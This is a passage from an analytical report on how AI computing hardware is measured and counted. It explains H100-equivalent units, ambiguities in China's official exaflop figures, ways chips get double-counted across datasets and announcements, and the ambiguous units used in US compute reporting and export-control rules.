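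These prices also leave out servers, networks and buildings, so dividing a company's whole capital budget by the price of a chip would greatly overestimate the number of chips.

The last column covers chip power only. A whole site draws about twice as much power as its chips, so a 100 MW data centre can run about 71,000 H100s rather than 143,000.

Even a chip's rated power may not be fixed. Chu and colleagues report that Nvidia offers two default settings for Rubin, 1,800 and 2,300 watts, and that customers can choose their own limit in software. An operator could therefore change a total in megawatts without changing the hardware. The higher default setting makes a rack draw 20% more power for a much smaller gain in speed.

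A company's computing power can grow faster than its electrical capacity because newer chips do more computation per watt. OpenAI has disclosed year-end figures for its data-centre capacity: 0.2 gigawatts (GW) in 2023, 0.6 GW in 2024 and 1.9 GW in 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) converts these to about 103,000, 386,000 and 1.74 million H100 equivalents (H100e). Over those two years, electrical capacity grew less than tenfold while computing power grew 17-fold.

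Converting gigawatts to H100e requires assumptions about which chips OpenAI was using, and Epoch's 90% range for the end of 2025 is 1.25 million to 2.19 million H100e. The gigawatt disclosure is more reliable than the H100e estimate, but it is a worse guide to what OpenAI could do with its hardware.

### China's exaflops

Governments tend to report computing power in exaflops. One exaflop is a million trillion operations per second, or 1,000 petaflops. WAM's *China's digital industry revenue rises 14.8%* (2026) gives the latest official figure for China's "intelligent computing" (mostly AI chips) as 2,592 exaflops at the end of September 2026, up 146% in a year.

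WAM doesn't give the number format, but CGTN (2026) reports an earlier figure, apparently from the same series, of 1.88 million petaflops in 16-bit format at the end of March. If the September figure is also in 16-bit format, it equals about 2.6 million H100s, compared with 1.3 million if it is in 8-bit format.

The Chinese Academy of Engineering (2025) cites a ministry figure of 90 exaflops of intelligent computing at the end of 2024. The same ministry reported 1,590 exaflops for 2025, according to China Daily's *China home to over 6,000 AI firms in 2025* (2026). The second figure is almost 18 times the first, and a national stock of AI chips does not grow that much in a year.

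The older figure is consistent with a 2023 Chinese government plan, translated by CSET, a Georgetown University research centre. The plan aimed for over 300 exaflops of total computing by 2025, with 35% of it, or about 105 exaflops, for intelligent computing. Reaching 90 exaflops by the end of 2024 would put China on track to meet that target, while 1,590 would be about 15 times the target.

The most likely explanation is a change of number format. An H100 is about 15 times as fast on 16-bit numbers as on ordinary 32-bit ones, so switching from 32 bits to 16 would account for most of the jump. The new figure can't be for ordinary 32-bit numbers, because 1,590 exaflops would then equal about 24 million H100s, more than Epoch thinks the world had bought by then.

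An industry estimate for 2024 also suggests that the method changed. The Chinese journalist Gu reported that the market research firm IDC and the server maker Inspur put China's intelligent computing that year at 725 exaflops, eight times the official figure. Growth from 725 to 1,590 exaflops in a year is fast but believable.

The newer series has a smaller oddity. Growth of 146% implies about 1,054 exaflops in September 2025, so the total must have risen by 51% in the last three months of that year, compared with 16 to 19% in each quarter of 2026. Either China switched on an unusual amount of hardware that autumn, or the ministry began counting facilities it had previously missed.

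The choice of what to count can affect the total almost as much as the choice of format. CAICT's *先进计算暨算力发展指数蓝皮书（2024 年）* (2025), a report by a Chinese government research institute, gives two totals for all of China's computing in 2023. Counting data centres and other facilities gives 230 exaflops, and counting equipment shipped over about six years gives 435.

Independent estimates of China's AI chips are lower than the official total. Chip Briefing's *Weekly* quotes a New York Times estimate that Chinese companies had about 1.16 million H100e at the end of 2025. The official total of 1,590 exaflops would equal 1.6 million H100e if it was measured at 16-bit precision. The two figures don't necessarily conflict, because the official one may include older or weaker chips that analysts don't track, and some of the capacity in China may belong to foreign companies.

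Comparisons between different kinds of exaflops can be very misleading. The Star's *China's dark compute power could be 6,000 times higher than current estimates* (2026) compares the ministry's 1,882 exaflops with China's total on the Top500, a public list of supercomputers. The Top500 ranks machines by measured speed on 64-bit numbers and includes only those whose owners submit results. An H100 is about 15 times as fast at 16 bits as at 64, so adjusting for format alone would cut the ratio from 6,000 to about 400. Most of the remaining gap is probably AI hardware whose owners never submitted results, which doesn't mean they hid it.

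Readers also need to check whether a total covers only AI or all computing. Interfax's *Китай намерен вчетверо увеличить общую производительность ИИ-систем к 2030 году* reports the 2,592 exaflops alongside a national total of over 3.1 million petaflops (3,100 exaflops), which also includes ordinary computing.

### The world total

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world's AI computing power at more than 15 million H100 equivalents (H100e). The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) dates the figure to 8 January 2026. The chips had a combined power rating of over 10 GW, about twice New York City's average consumption. Servers and cooling usually double the power needed, so the chips' data centres would need around 20 GW.

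In May, Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) gave a higher estimate of about 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025. It put sales by the end of September 2025 at about 16 million, so the January total probably covered an earlier date, and the increase doesn't mean that Epoch had previously missed 5 million H100e.

Of the 20 million H100e, about 16 million were running at the end of 2025 if chips take three months to install, or about 12 million if they take six. CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips, said in May 2025 that installation took about three months, and later that year said it took weeks. That makes 16 million more plausible, although other companies may be slower and some chips pass through a server maker first.

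A total in H100 equivalents (H100e) is less sensitive to missing chips than a simple count, because the chips that analysts know least about are often old and slow. Amazon has disclosed 1.4 million of its Trainium2 chips, each worth about two-thirds of an H100. Estimates of its older AI chips range from 200,000 to 1 million, so Amazon could have between 1.6 million and 2.4 million chips in total, a difference of 50%. But each older chip is worth only about 0.2 of an H100, so the total in H100e ranges from about 0.97 million to 1.13 million, a difference of 16%.

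Epoch estimates that the stock has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. If that rate has held, chip makers had sold nearly 50 million H100e by the end of September 2026. This figure is extrapolated from the 20 million and would be too high if sales growth has slowed.

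## How does the same computing hardware get counted twice?

Epoch AI counts chips when their designers sell them, so its world total includes each chip once. But server makers, cloud companies, AI developers and data-centre builders also publish figures about the same chips. Even if each figure is accurate, adding two of them can count some of the hardware twice.

### Chips, trays, racks and clusters

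Suppose a company owns one cluster of 100 NVL72 racks and fills in an inventory form with a line for each kind of equipment.

| Line on the form | Number | AI chips it contains |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | 7,200 | 7,200 |
| Server trays | 1,800 | 7,200 |
| Racks | 100 | 7,200 |
| Clusters | 1 | 7,200 |
| Sum of the lines | 9,101 | 28,800 |

The company has 7,200 chips. Adding the middle column gives 9,101 "items", 26% more. The error is much bigger if someone converts each line to computing power before adding, because every line describes the whole cluster. At 2.53 H100e per chip, the cluster has about 18,200 H100e, but the four lines total about 72,900.

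Most readers would spot the problem in a table like this one, but it is harder to notice when the part and the whole come from separate announcements. For example, Epoch AI estimates that about 700,000 of Amazon's 1.4 million Trainium2 chips were at a single campus in Indiana at the end of 2025. A list with Amazon's total on one line and the campus on another would add up to 2.1 million chips.

Outsiders sometimes can't tell whether announcements overlap. Meta announced two clusters of 24,000 H100s each, and in late 2024 it built one with 100,000. Epoch AI says it is unclear whether Meta made the new cluster by expanding or merging the earlier ones. The three clusters could contain between 100,000 and 148,000 chips in total.

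Expansions cause the same problem. Colossus, a data centre xAI built in Memphis, opened with 100,000 chips in September 2024 and had 200,000 by February 2025. Adding up a database with a separate entry for each stage would give 300,000 chips. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) compiled 825 entries and dropped older ones from its totals once a newer entry for the same system was running.

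They also removed 92 possible duplicates, meaning entries with more than a 25% chance of repeating another one. This rule leaves out some real machines, because it removes even an entry with a 70% chance of being a separate system. That is reasonable for a study of growth trends, but it would bias a world total downwards.

Counting by cluster can also miss chips that aren't in a large enough cluster. Pilz and colleagues include a system only if it has at least 1% of the performance of the leading system. When Colossus led with 200,000 chips, the threshold was about 2,000 H100s. A company with ten separate machines of 1,500 H100s each would then own 15,000 chips and have no entries in the dataset.

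### The chip's price inside the server's price

Adding up the revenue of chip and server companies can count a chip twice, because the price of a server includes the chips inside it. Epoch AI cites a 2023 estimate that the eight H100s in a server cost $195,000, and the whole server about $270,000. If Nvidia sells the chips to a server maker such as Dell, and Dell sells the finished server, the two companies report a total of $465,000 in revenue. But the customer bought only $270,000 of hardware, so the total is 72% too high.

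To avoid this, an analyst can count only the final sale, or add up what each company contributes. Here Nvidia contributes $195,000 and Dell $75,000 (ignoring what they paid other suppliers), which again gives $270,000. Economists call each company's contribution its value added, and they use it to calculate national income without double-counting.

Trade statistics usually record the full value of goods each time they cross a border. If the Nvidia chips for one server go from Taiwan to a factory in Mexico, and the finished server then goes to Texas, world exports rise by $465,000. An analyst who divided that sum by the price of a server would count almost two servers instead of one.

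Sales records can also put hardware in the wrong country. About 20% of Nvidia's revenue in its latest financial year came from customers with headquarters in Taiwan, according to Epoch AI. These customers often build servers for other companies, and Nvidia estimates that end customers in the United States and Europe accounted for 76% of its data-centre revenue from them. Someone who credited all this hardware to Taiwan, then added what American cloud companies say they own, would count much of it twice.

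Nvidia can earn revenue from the same chip more than once, first when it sells the chip and again when its cloud customers pay to use it. This happens because Nvidia runs a cloud service mostly on chips that it has sold to Oracle and smaller cloud companies and then rented back. Nvidia reports both kinds of revenue under "Compute", along with revenue from some software.

Nvidia earned about $2 billion of its roughly $100 billion in 2024 Compute revenue from cloud services and software. Dividing that $2 billion by a price of about $28,000 per chip would add about 70,000 chips that don't exist. Epoch AI tries to avoid this by assuming that hardware accounts for only 95 to 99% of Compute revenue. When Nvidia sells a chip and then rents it back, Epoch AI counts one sale and credits the chip to the buyer.

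Estimates based on revenue can also leave out hardware. A company that designs chips for its own data centres has no sales to report, so Epoch AI estimates the number of Google's TPUs from what Google pays Broadcom. Nvidia's unsold stock doesn't appear in its revenue either. Its total inventory was worth $21 billion at the end of 2025, or about 30% of a quarter's sales.

### Owners and users

Suppose a cloud firm owns 10,000 chips and rents 5,000 of them to an AI developer, which also owns 3,000 chips.

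| | Used by the cloud firm | Used by the developer | Total owned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owned by the cloud firm | 5,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
| Owned by the developer | 0 | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| Total used | 5,000 | 8,000 | 13,000 |

The total is 13,000 chips whether we count by owner or by user. But the cloud firm is likely to report the 10,000 it owns, and the developer the 8,000 it can use. Those figures add up to 18,000 because both include the 5,000 rented chips. Adding the chips the cloud firm uses itself to those the developer owns gives only 8,000, because neither figure includes the rented chips. The notes on the plutonium form prevent both errors.

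Epoch AI estimates that SpaceX's two Colossus data centres had about 1.4 million H100e in mid-2026. In May, Anthropic agreed to rent all of the first one, which has about 280,000 H100e, and part of the second. Adding Anthropic's 280,000 to SpaceX's 1.4 million would count the first data centre twice and give 1.68 million, 20% more than the two data centres have. Epoch instead subtracts the rented capacity from SpaceX's total, which leaves about 1.1 million H100e for SpaceX's own AI lab.

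More than two companies can count the same chip. According to Epoch AI, CoreWeave owns and operates AI chips, and Microsoft rents capacity from companies like CoreWeave and rents it out to its own customers. CoreWeave could report such a chip as owned, Microsoft as part of its cloud, and the final customer as capacity it uses. One customer, almost certainly Microsoft, provided 45% of CoreWeave's revenue in early 2026. If that share also applied to CoreWeave's chips, about 350,000 of the 781,000 H100e it had running at the end of 2025 could appear in both companies' figures.

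Shared ownership can also lead to double-counting. Outside investors own part of the second Colossus data centre, but Epoch AI attributes all of it to xAI for simplicity. This causes no double-counting unless someone also lists the investors' share separately.

### Epoch's three datasets

Epoch AI keeps chip sales, owners and users in separate datasets. The sales dataset counts chips when their designers sell them. The owners dataset assigns most of those chips to the companies that own them, so a rented chip is listed under the cloud company. The users dataset estimates how much computing power five AI developers have for research, training and serving customers, whoever owns the hardware. A chip that Nvidia sold to Oracle and that Oracle rents to OpenAI is included in all three datasets, so adding their totals would count it three times.

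The table gives Epoch AI's central estimates for the end of 2025.

| Company | Owned (million H100e) | Used by its AI developers (million H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 4.98 | 1.58 |
| Meta | 2.31 | 1.00 |
| xAI | about 0.55 | 0.64 |
| OpenAI | almost none | 1.74 |
| Anthropic | almost none | 1.19 |

Google owned 4.98 million H100e, more than three times as much as its AI lab, Google DeepMind, used. About 1.6 million of the difference was chips that were not yet running, and about 1.8 million went to cloud customers and other parts of Google, such as its advertising business. Anthropic was one of those customers, so adding its 1.19 million to Google's total would count some chips twice. The overlap is hard to calculate because Anthropic also rented from Amazon, and neither Google nor Amazon says exactly how much it provides.

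The estimate for DeepMind is much less certain than the one for Google's total because Google doesn't disclose how it divides its chips. Epoch puts DeepMind's use between 1.0 and 2.5 million H100e. Policymakers may be more interested in who uses the chips, but it is easier to count them accurately by owner.

It can also be unclear who is using a chip. Amazon, Google and Microsoft let their own customers run models from OpenAI or Anthropic, and either the cloud company or the developer could be counted as the user of those chips. Epoch AI includes them in Anthropic's total because Anthropic pays for the computing power and records all the sales as its own revenue. It tries to exclude them from OpenAI's total because Microsoft paid for the computing power and OpenAI recorded only 20% of the revenue. This choice could change the estimates by 10 to 25%. It also means that two developers whose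 models run in the same way could get different totals if their contracts differed.

These rules need updating when the way chips are sold changes. Until the end of 2025, Epoch AI attributed every TPU to Google. Anthropic has since ordered $21 billion worth directly from Broadcom, and Epoch expects roughly 600,000 of those chips to arrive in 2026. An analyst who added them to Anthropic's total without removing them from Google's would count about 600,000 TPUs twice.

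Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) takes a simpler approach. It lists Nvidia chips by the company that owns or operates them and says that it does not count tenants again, which prevents most double-counting between cloud companies and their customers. But it describes its unit incorrectly, saying chips are "counted by GPU dies, so one NVL72 rack equals 72 GPUs", when the rack has 72 chips and 144 dies.

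The index's figures seem to be in chips. For example, it lists about 110,000 GPUs at the second Colossus site, which matches Epoch's chip count for one phase of that project. A reader who followed the description and divided the figures by two would count only half the chips.

### Chips that no owner reports

Smuggled chips can be missing from any count that relies on what owners report. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought Nvidia chips worth 300,000 to 1.6 million H100e into mainland China in 2024 and 2025. Its median estimate for the Nvidia chips that Chinese customers have bought legally since 2022 is 400,000 H100e. Adding the smuggled chips would make the estimate of China's Nvidia computing power 1.75 to 5 times as large. The effect on China's total would be smaller, because the total also includes Huawei and AMD chips.

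The smuggled chips would not add to the world total, because Nvidia had already sold them to somebody. Epoch thinks most of them passed through server makers or small Asian cloud companies, so it had already counted them in its "Other" category before it estimated how many were smuggled. An analyst who added 1.6 million H100e to worldwide sales would count them twice. The right correction is to move them from one owner's total to another's.

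### Retired, stored and resold chips

Reports often present sales figures as counts of working hardware. The Decoder, for example, described Epoch's 15 million H100e as existing "global computing capacity", but the database behind that figure records sales, including some chips that have since worn out and others that are still in warehouses.

Epoch AI, which does not subtract retired chips, gives their typical lifespan as three to six years. The size of the error depends on growth. If cumulative sales grow 3.3-fold a year, they were a thirty-sixth of their present size three years ago, so only 2.8% of the chips (weighted by computing power) are more than three years old. In general:

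Share past its lifespan = 1 ÷ (annual growth factor)^(lifespan in years)

The table applies this formula to different growth rates, assuming that each rate has lasted a long time.

| Growth in cumulative sales | Retired, if chips last 3 years | Retired, if chips last 6 years |
|---|---|---|
| 3.3-fold a year | 3% | 0.1% |
| 2-fold a year | 13% | 2% |
| 1.5-fold a year | 30% | 9% |
| 1.2-fold a year | 58% | 33% |

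At the recent growth rate, ignoring chip retirement makes little difference to the total. If growth slowed to 20% a year and stayed there, dead chips could eventually make up more than half of it.

Retired chips, like missing ones, affect a simple count more than a total in H100e. Retiring a million A100s would remove 5% of the roughly 20 million AI chips sold by late 2025, but less than 2% of their computing power.

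CoreWeave's records suggest that some chips go out of service in much less than three years. The company had 17,000 GPUs at the end of 2022, many of them not designed for large AI models. Epoch AI estimates it added about 44,200 H100s in 2023, which would bring the cumulative total to 61,200, but CoreWeave reported only 53,000 at the end of that year. Epoch assumes CoreWeave had retired about half of its 2022 GPUs, which leaves 52,700.

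Assuming a fixed lifespan can also remove working chips from the count. Epoch assumes that CoreWeave will retire nothing in 2026, because customers still want its older chips. A rule that removed every chip after three years would leave out many of the H100s sold in 2023, even if they were in use every day.

When sales are growing fast, uninstalled chips inflate a count of working compute more than retired chips do. Epoch AI estimates that 69% of the computing power Google owned was running at the end of 2025, and 74% of Meta's. Counting everything Google owned as running would overstate its working capacity by about 45%. The 69% and 74% figures are based on an assumed delay of six weeks to six months between sale and use, because neither company publishes the actual delay.

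Problems can lengthen the delay. In early 2025, overheating in GB200 racks reportedly held up many installations for months after the hardware arrived.

Assuming the same delay between sale and use for every chip can lead to an undercount. Epoch gives the extreme example of an industry where two-thirds of chips begin running a year after they are sold and the rest almost immediately. With cumulative sales growing 3.3-fold a year, about 54% of the computing power sold so far would be running. An analyst who applied a one-year delay to every chip would estimate 30%.

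Adding up purchases counts resold chips more than once. If a cloud company buys 10,000 H100s and later sells them to a university, the two buyers' records add up to 20,000. Counting only the designer's original sale avoids this, but it doesn't show where the chips are now. Counting what each organisation holds on the same date avoids the duplication and shows the new owner, provided the university reports its holdings.

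### One project, several announcements

Several companies could announce the chips at Stargate Abilene, a data centre in Texas, as their own. Epoch AI reports that Crusoe and Blue Owl own or co-own the site, Oracle is buying all the computing hardware, and OpenAI is the user. The Financial Times reported a plan for 400,000 GB200 chips there. If Crusoe, Oracle and OpenAI each listed these chips among their projects, a reader adding up the three lists would count them as 1.2 million chips.

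Counts of planned chips can also include chips already installed. Epoch estimates that Abilene had about 100,000 Blackwell chips by September 2025. These were presumably the first of the 400,000 planned for the site, so adding the two figures would count them twice.

The Financial Times put the cost of Abilene's 400,000 chips at $40 billion, but Epoch says GB200 racks typically cost less than $50,000 per chip, or about $20 billion in total. Dividing $40 billion by $50,000 would give 800,000 chips, twice the reported number. Epoch suggests that the budget may cover a later expansion or equipment other than computers.

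A planned data centre can be counted several times before construction starts if its developer requests electricity connections from more than one utility. A developer that wants to build one 500-megawatt data centre might apply to three utilities and choose whichever offers power first. The utilities would then have 1,500 megawatts of requests in total, and none of them could tell from its own files that the developer would drop two of the three.

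Epoch AI organises its data-centre records by site, so a project gets one entry however many companies announce it. Epoch includes a planned site only if construction has started and it thinks the site has a significant chance of being finished. In the 500-megawatt example, this rule would exclude the two requests that never led to a building.

Epoch also uses satellite images and building permits to track each site in stages, which matters because large data centres take years to fill. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* says companies don't always explain these stages when they announce a site. It forecast that Microsoft's Fairwater data centre would open its first phase in March 2026 and be fully running in September 2027. Counting the full capacity from the opening date would be 18 months too early.

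Pilz and colleagues label planned systems and leave them out of their analysis. They removed 113 planned systems, the possible duplicates and other unsuitable entries, which left 470 of the original 825 entries. The planned systems were to contain 920,000 H100s, compared with 830,000 H100s and H200s in systems confirmed to be operating. Including them would have more than doubled the total for these chips.

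The gap is even larger for newer hardware. On 1 July 2026, Air Street Press listed 100,128 GB200 and GB300 chips as deployed, 308,640 as being installed and 1.66 million as announced. Adding the three categories would give about 2.07 million, more than 20 times the number deployed.

The index also has a chart of contracts in gigawatts. OpenAI has signed deals for 26 gigawatts: 10 with Nvidia, 6 with AMD and 10 with Broadcom. It was using about 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, so most of the hardware in those deals did not yet exist. That hardware will need data centres to house it, so adding the capacity of OpenAI's data-centre partners to the chip deals would count the same future hardware twice.

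Counting planned and operating chips separately works only if someone updates the labels. Air Street's figure of 100,128 deployed chips looks far too low beside Epoch AI's estimates for just two sites: about 100,000 Blackwells at Abilene by September 2025, and another 110,000 running at the second Colossus data centre a month later. In July 2026, the index still listed about 110,000 chips at Colossus as being installed. These could be a second batch, but Epoch thinks that batch was running by April.

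Missing sites are probably a bigger problem than duplicates in the other two databases. Pilz and colleagues estimate that their dataset covers only 10 to 20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity, including less than 4% of Google's TPUs. Epoch AI estimates that its data-centre records cover 45% of the AI computing power in use, with a range of 30 to 78%. Its researchers find sites through sources such as company announcements, news reports and other databases, so they can miss obscure ones. Many data centres are smaller than 100 megawatts, and the missing ones could together hold a significant amount of computing power.

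## Which units do compute rules and treaty proposals use, and what goes wrong?

Researchers can count only the sites they find, but a government can order companies to report what they have. The order has to specify a unit and what to include in the count, and companies will disagree about what they must report if the wording is vague.

### A threshold with no number format

In October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which required companies to report large computing clusters to the US government, including each cluster's location and total computing power. The order covered machines "physically co-located in a single datacenter", joined by links of over 100 gigabits per second (Gbit/s), with a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second (100 exaflops) for training AI (Federal Register, 2023).

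The definition didn't name a number format or mention sparsity, so the threshold could mean very different numbers of H100s.

| Reading of the threshold | Speed of one H100 (trillion operations per second) | H100s needed |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit, dense | 989 | about 101,000 |
| 8-bit, dense | 1,979 | about 51,000 |
| 8-bit, with sparsity | 3,958 | about 25,000 |

The choice between counting at 16 bits and at 8 bits could have decided whether xAI had to report its Colossus data centre when it opened in 2024 with 100,000 chips. If all of them were H100s, they could do 98.9 exaflops at 16 bits, 1% below the reporting threshold, but almost twice the threshold at 8 bits.

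The words "theoretical maximum" favour the highest speed on the specification sheet, the one with sparsity. The words "for training AI" favour a speed that developers reach in training, which rarely uses sparsity. A company's lawyers could defend any of the three readings.

The range is wider for newer chips. Even without sparsity, the threshold could mean 40,000 B300s at 16-bit speed or about 6,700 at 4-bit speed.

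In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule to put the order into practice, published in the Federal Register as *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). The proposed rule excluded sparsity and counted a multiplication followed by an addition as two operations, because counting the pair as one would halve a chip's stated speed. But it still didn't name a number format, so the cluster threshold could mean 51,000 H100s or 101,000. The department thought that between zero and 15 companies exceeded its thresholds for clusters and models.

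President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the department had made the draft final.

### Where does one cluster end?

A company could avoid the order's threshold without giving up any chips, because a cluster had to meet every condition at once. Suppose a company has 120,000 H100s and uses the 16-bit reading. In one data centre, the chips can do 119 exaflops, so the company must report them. If it puts 60,000 in each of two data centres, each site has only 59 exaflops, so the company has nothing to report. Large sites often have several buildings, so the company might also argue that each building is a separate data centre.

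The Commerce Department's draft removed the requirement that the machines be in one data centre and raised the required link speed to more than 300 Gbit/s. It kept the order's phrase "transitively connected", so if machine A is linked to B, and B to C, all three belong to the same cluster. Large cloud companies' long-distance cables carry far more than 300 Gbit/s, so all of a company's data centres could count as one cluster under the new definition.

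It could also have changed nothing, because the draft regulation refers to "data center networking", which might mean only the network inside a data centre. The request for comments in the same document just uses "networking". The company with two sites has one cluster if networking between sites counts, and none if it doesn't.

Neither text explained how to measure the speed of a link. A server with eight 200 Gbit/s ports has 1,600 Gbit/s in total, but no single port exceeds 300 Gbit/s.

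Link speed is also becoming a weaker test of whether two sites can train a model together. A model with 70 billion 16-bit weights takes up 1,120 gigabits, which a 100 Gbit/s link can send in about 11 seconds. If the sites have to exchange that much data after every ten-second training step, they spend more than half their time waiting. But some training methods let each site work alone for hundreds of steps, and sites that exchange results every half hour wait less than 1% of the time. These methods can make training less efficient, so a company is unlikely to adopt them only to avoid reporting, though it might if it wanted to hide something.

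The order also told the Commerce Department to propose reporting rules for American cloud companies whose foreign customers train large models. Until the department set its own test, a model would count only if it took more than 10^26 operations and was trained on a cluster that met the definition. A foreign customer who split the work between two smaller data centres would not meet the test, no matter how large the model was.

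The order used a threshold of 10^26 operations, without the cluster condition, for models built by companies that reported directly to the government. That works better, since the number of operations in a training run doesn't depend on how many buildings the chips are in. But this number measures the work a developer has done, so it can't replace a count of the hardware.

### One cluster in several notices

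The draft rule would have made it easy to count a cluster twice. Companies would have had to notify the department every quarter about clusters they planned to acquire in the next six months. The notice due on 15 April would have covered plans up to 15 October, and the one due on 15 July would have covered plans up to 15 January, so a cluster that a company planned to buy in September would have been in both. Anyone who added up the notices for a year would have counted most new clusters about twice.

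Different companies could also report the same cluster, because the duty applied to "acquiring, developing, or coming into possession" of one. Crusoe and Oracle might both have had to report Stargate Abilene, and OpenAI might have had to as well if renting counted as possession.

Selling a cluster or shutting it down didn't trigger a notice, so a running total based on these notices alone could only go up. The department planned to send follow-up questions and expected companies to report changes, so it might have learned of sales that way.

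Those questions had to cover training plans, security, ownership of model weights and safety tests. The list didn't mention the location or computing power of clusters, although the executive order required companies to report both. The department could have asked about both, but the rule as drafted guaranteed only that it would learn which companies had crossed the threshold.

### 50,000 GPUs or 790 million TPP?

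In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI diffusion rule, which limited how much AI computing power most countries could buy from American companies. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) described the cap as "the equivalent of 50,000 advanced GPUs per country", or twice that for governments that signed a security arrangement with the United States. The rule itself set the cap in TPP, the US export-control score. According to *The Parting Blow*, a summary by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, each country could import 790 million TPP from 2025 to 2027, after which officials would presume against granting more licences.

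The two figures agree for H100s but not for newer chips.

| Chip | TPP of one chip | Chips within a cap of 790 million TPP |
|---|---|---|
| H100 | 15,824 | about 49,900 |
| B200 | 40,000 | 19,750 |
| B300 | 60,000 | about 13,200 |

A country that took "50,000 advanced GPUs" literally and ordered 50,000 B300s would need 3 billion TPP, almost four times its allocation. The allocation was enough for only 182 full GB300 racks. The White House wrote "equivalent", but a headline can easily omit that word.

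TPP is a better unit than chip count for limiting computing power, because a cap on the number of chips allows more computing power with each new generation. But a B300 uses 50% more of a buyer's TPP allocation than a B200, even if the buyer never needs the B300's faster 4-bit arithmetic.

The cap covered only chips on the US control list, meaning those with at least 4,800 TPP, or at least 1,600 TPP and a "performance density" of 5.92 or more. Performance density is TPP divided by the area of the die in square millimetres. The H20 has 2,368 TPP and a die of about 814 square millimetres, so its density is about 2.9 and it missed both limits. A country could have bought 330,000 H20s, with about as much total TPP as the whole cap, without using any of its allocation. Companies with a special approved status could also buy chips outside the country caps, and chips already in a country before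 2025 didn't count.

The diffusion rule's legal status is unclear, though people often describe it as rescinded. In May 2025 the Commerce Department announced that it planned to rescind and replace the rule and would not enforce it. The law firm Pillsbury reports that the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, later found that the department had not taken the formal steps to rescind it. The rule was still in the Code of Federal Regulations. Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the department submitted for review a final rule meant to rescind parts of the diffusion rule, then withdrew it in March. A reader who finds the 790 million cap in the code could think that officials still apply it.

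### Half of which total?

In January 2026 the United States made it easier to export some AI chips to China. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), officials consider applications case by case for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 qualifies, while the B200 exceeds both limits. An exporter can't ship more to China and Macau than half of what it shows was shipped to customers in the United States.

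The bureau, the Commerce Department's export-control agency, describes this cap in two ways. The rule's introduction limits exports to half of US shipments "of that product", which sounds like a count of chips. The certification exporters must provide compares the "aggregate TPP" of exports with the aggregate TPP shipped in the United States for "the same advanced computing commodities". Exporters must also state how many units they have shipped to American customers, but that number doesn't set the cap. The cap is in TPP, because the certification is part of the regulation and the introduction only explains it.

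For a single model of chip, the limit is the same whether it is set in TPP or in number of chips. Every H200 of the same version has the same TPP, so half of the TPP is half of the chips. If American customers have bought a million, exporters can send 500,000 to China under either unit.

The choice matters if officials let an exporter combine several chip models. Suppose a company has sold the following chips in the United States. Models A and B meet the limits for export to China, but C is too powerful.

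| Chip | Sold in the United States | TPP of one chip | Total TPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000,000 | 16,000 | 16.0 billion |
| B | 400,000 | 8,000 | 3.2 billion |
| C | 1,000,000 | 40,000 | 40.0 billion |

The next table shows how many A chips the company could export under different versions of a 50% cap.

| Cap | Most A chips exported | Most TPP exported |
|---|---|---|
| Half the units of each model | 500,000 | 9.6 billion, including 200,000 B chips |
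| Half the combined TPP of A and B | 600,000 | 9.6 billion |
| Half the combined units of A and B | 700,000 | 11.2 billion |
| Half the combined TPP of all three | 1,850,000 | 29.6 billion |

Combining units lets the company use its sales of a weak chip to export more of a strong one. Combining the TPP of A and B prevents China from getting more than half of their total computing power, but all the chips the company sends can still be A chips. If C also counts towards the total, the company can send China almost twice as many A chips as it sold to Americans.

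The word "same" in the certification rules out including C. The most natural reading of "same" is also that each model should be compared only with itself, as the phrase "that product" in the introduction suggests. But an application can cover more than one kind of chip, and the certification doesn't explicitly forbid combining them.

It is less clear when two chips count as the same product. The certification identifies a product by its TPP, memory bandwidth, connections to other chips, memory capacity and peak power. Nvidia sells the H200 in a 700-watt version and a slower one that uses up to 600 watts. These could count as two products, each with its own cap. A chip made only for China, as the H20 was, would have a cap of zero because nobody in the United States had bought it.

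The calculation is based on all US shipments since the product went on sale. It therefore includes chips that American customers have since thrown away, and an exporter can still count old sales after Americans have stopped buying the product.

Two exporters could count the same US sales. For example, Nvidia might ship a million H200s to American customers, 400,000 of them through a server maker, and both companies might apply to export H200s. From their own records, Nvidia could claim a cap of 500,000 and the server maker 200,000, for a total of 700,000. The correct combined cap is 500,000, because the text refers to total exports, not just the applicant's. But neither company can see the other's exports, so the bureau would have to add them up and remove the duplicates.

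An independent laboratory must test a sample of the chips before they leave the United States, to check that their speed and memory match those in the application. The laboratory doesn't have to check how many chips the company has sold, though the bureau can check that itself.

### Chips, servers and memory on the control list

The US control list covers AI chips under entry 3A090.a and computers and components that contain them under 4A090.a, according to ArentFox Schiff's summary. A server with eight of these chips therefore falls under a different entry from a loose chip.

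A cap on items would therefore be easy to exploit. If American customers had bought 200,000 loose H200s and 100,000 eight-chip servers, that would be 300,000 items but a million chips. An exporter allowed to send half as many items could send 150,000 servers, which contain 1.2 million chips. Adding up the TPP of all the chips avoids this problem.

The TPP limit of 21,000 for exports to China has to apply to each chip separately. Eight H200s have a combined TPP of about 127,000, so a server with eight of them would not qualify if officials compared the total with the limit.

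High-bandwidth memory has its own entry on the control list when sold separately, but it counts as part of the chip once it is packaged with an AI processor. The amount of packaged memory is reported under the 2026 rule as one of the chip's specifications, so a chip with eight memory stacks counts as one item rather than nine.

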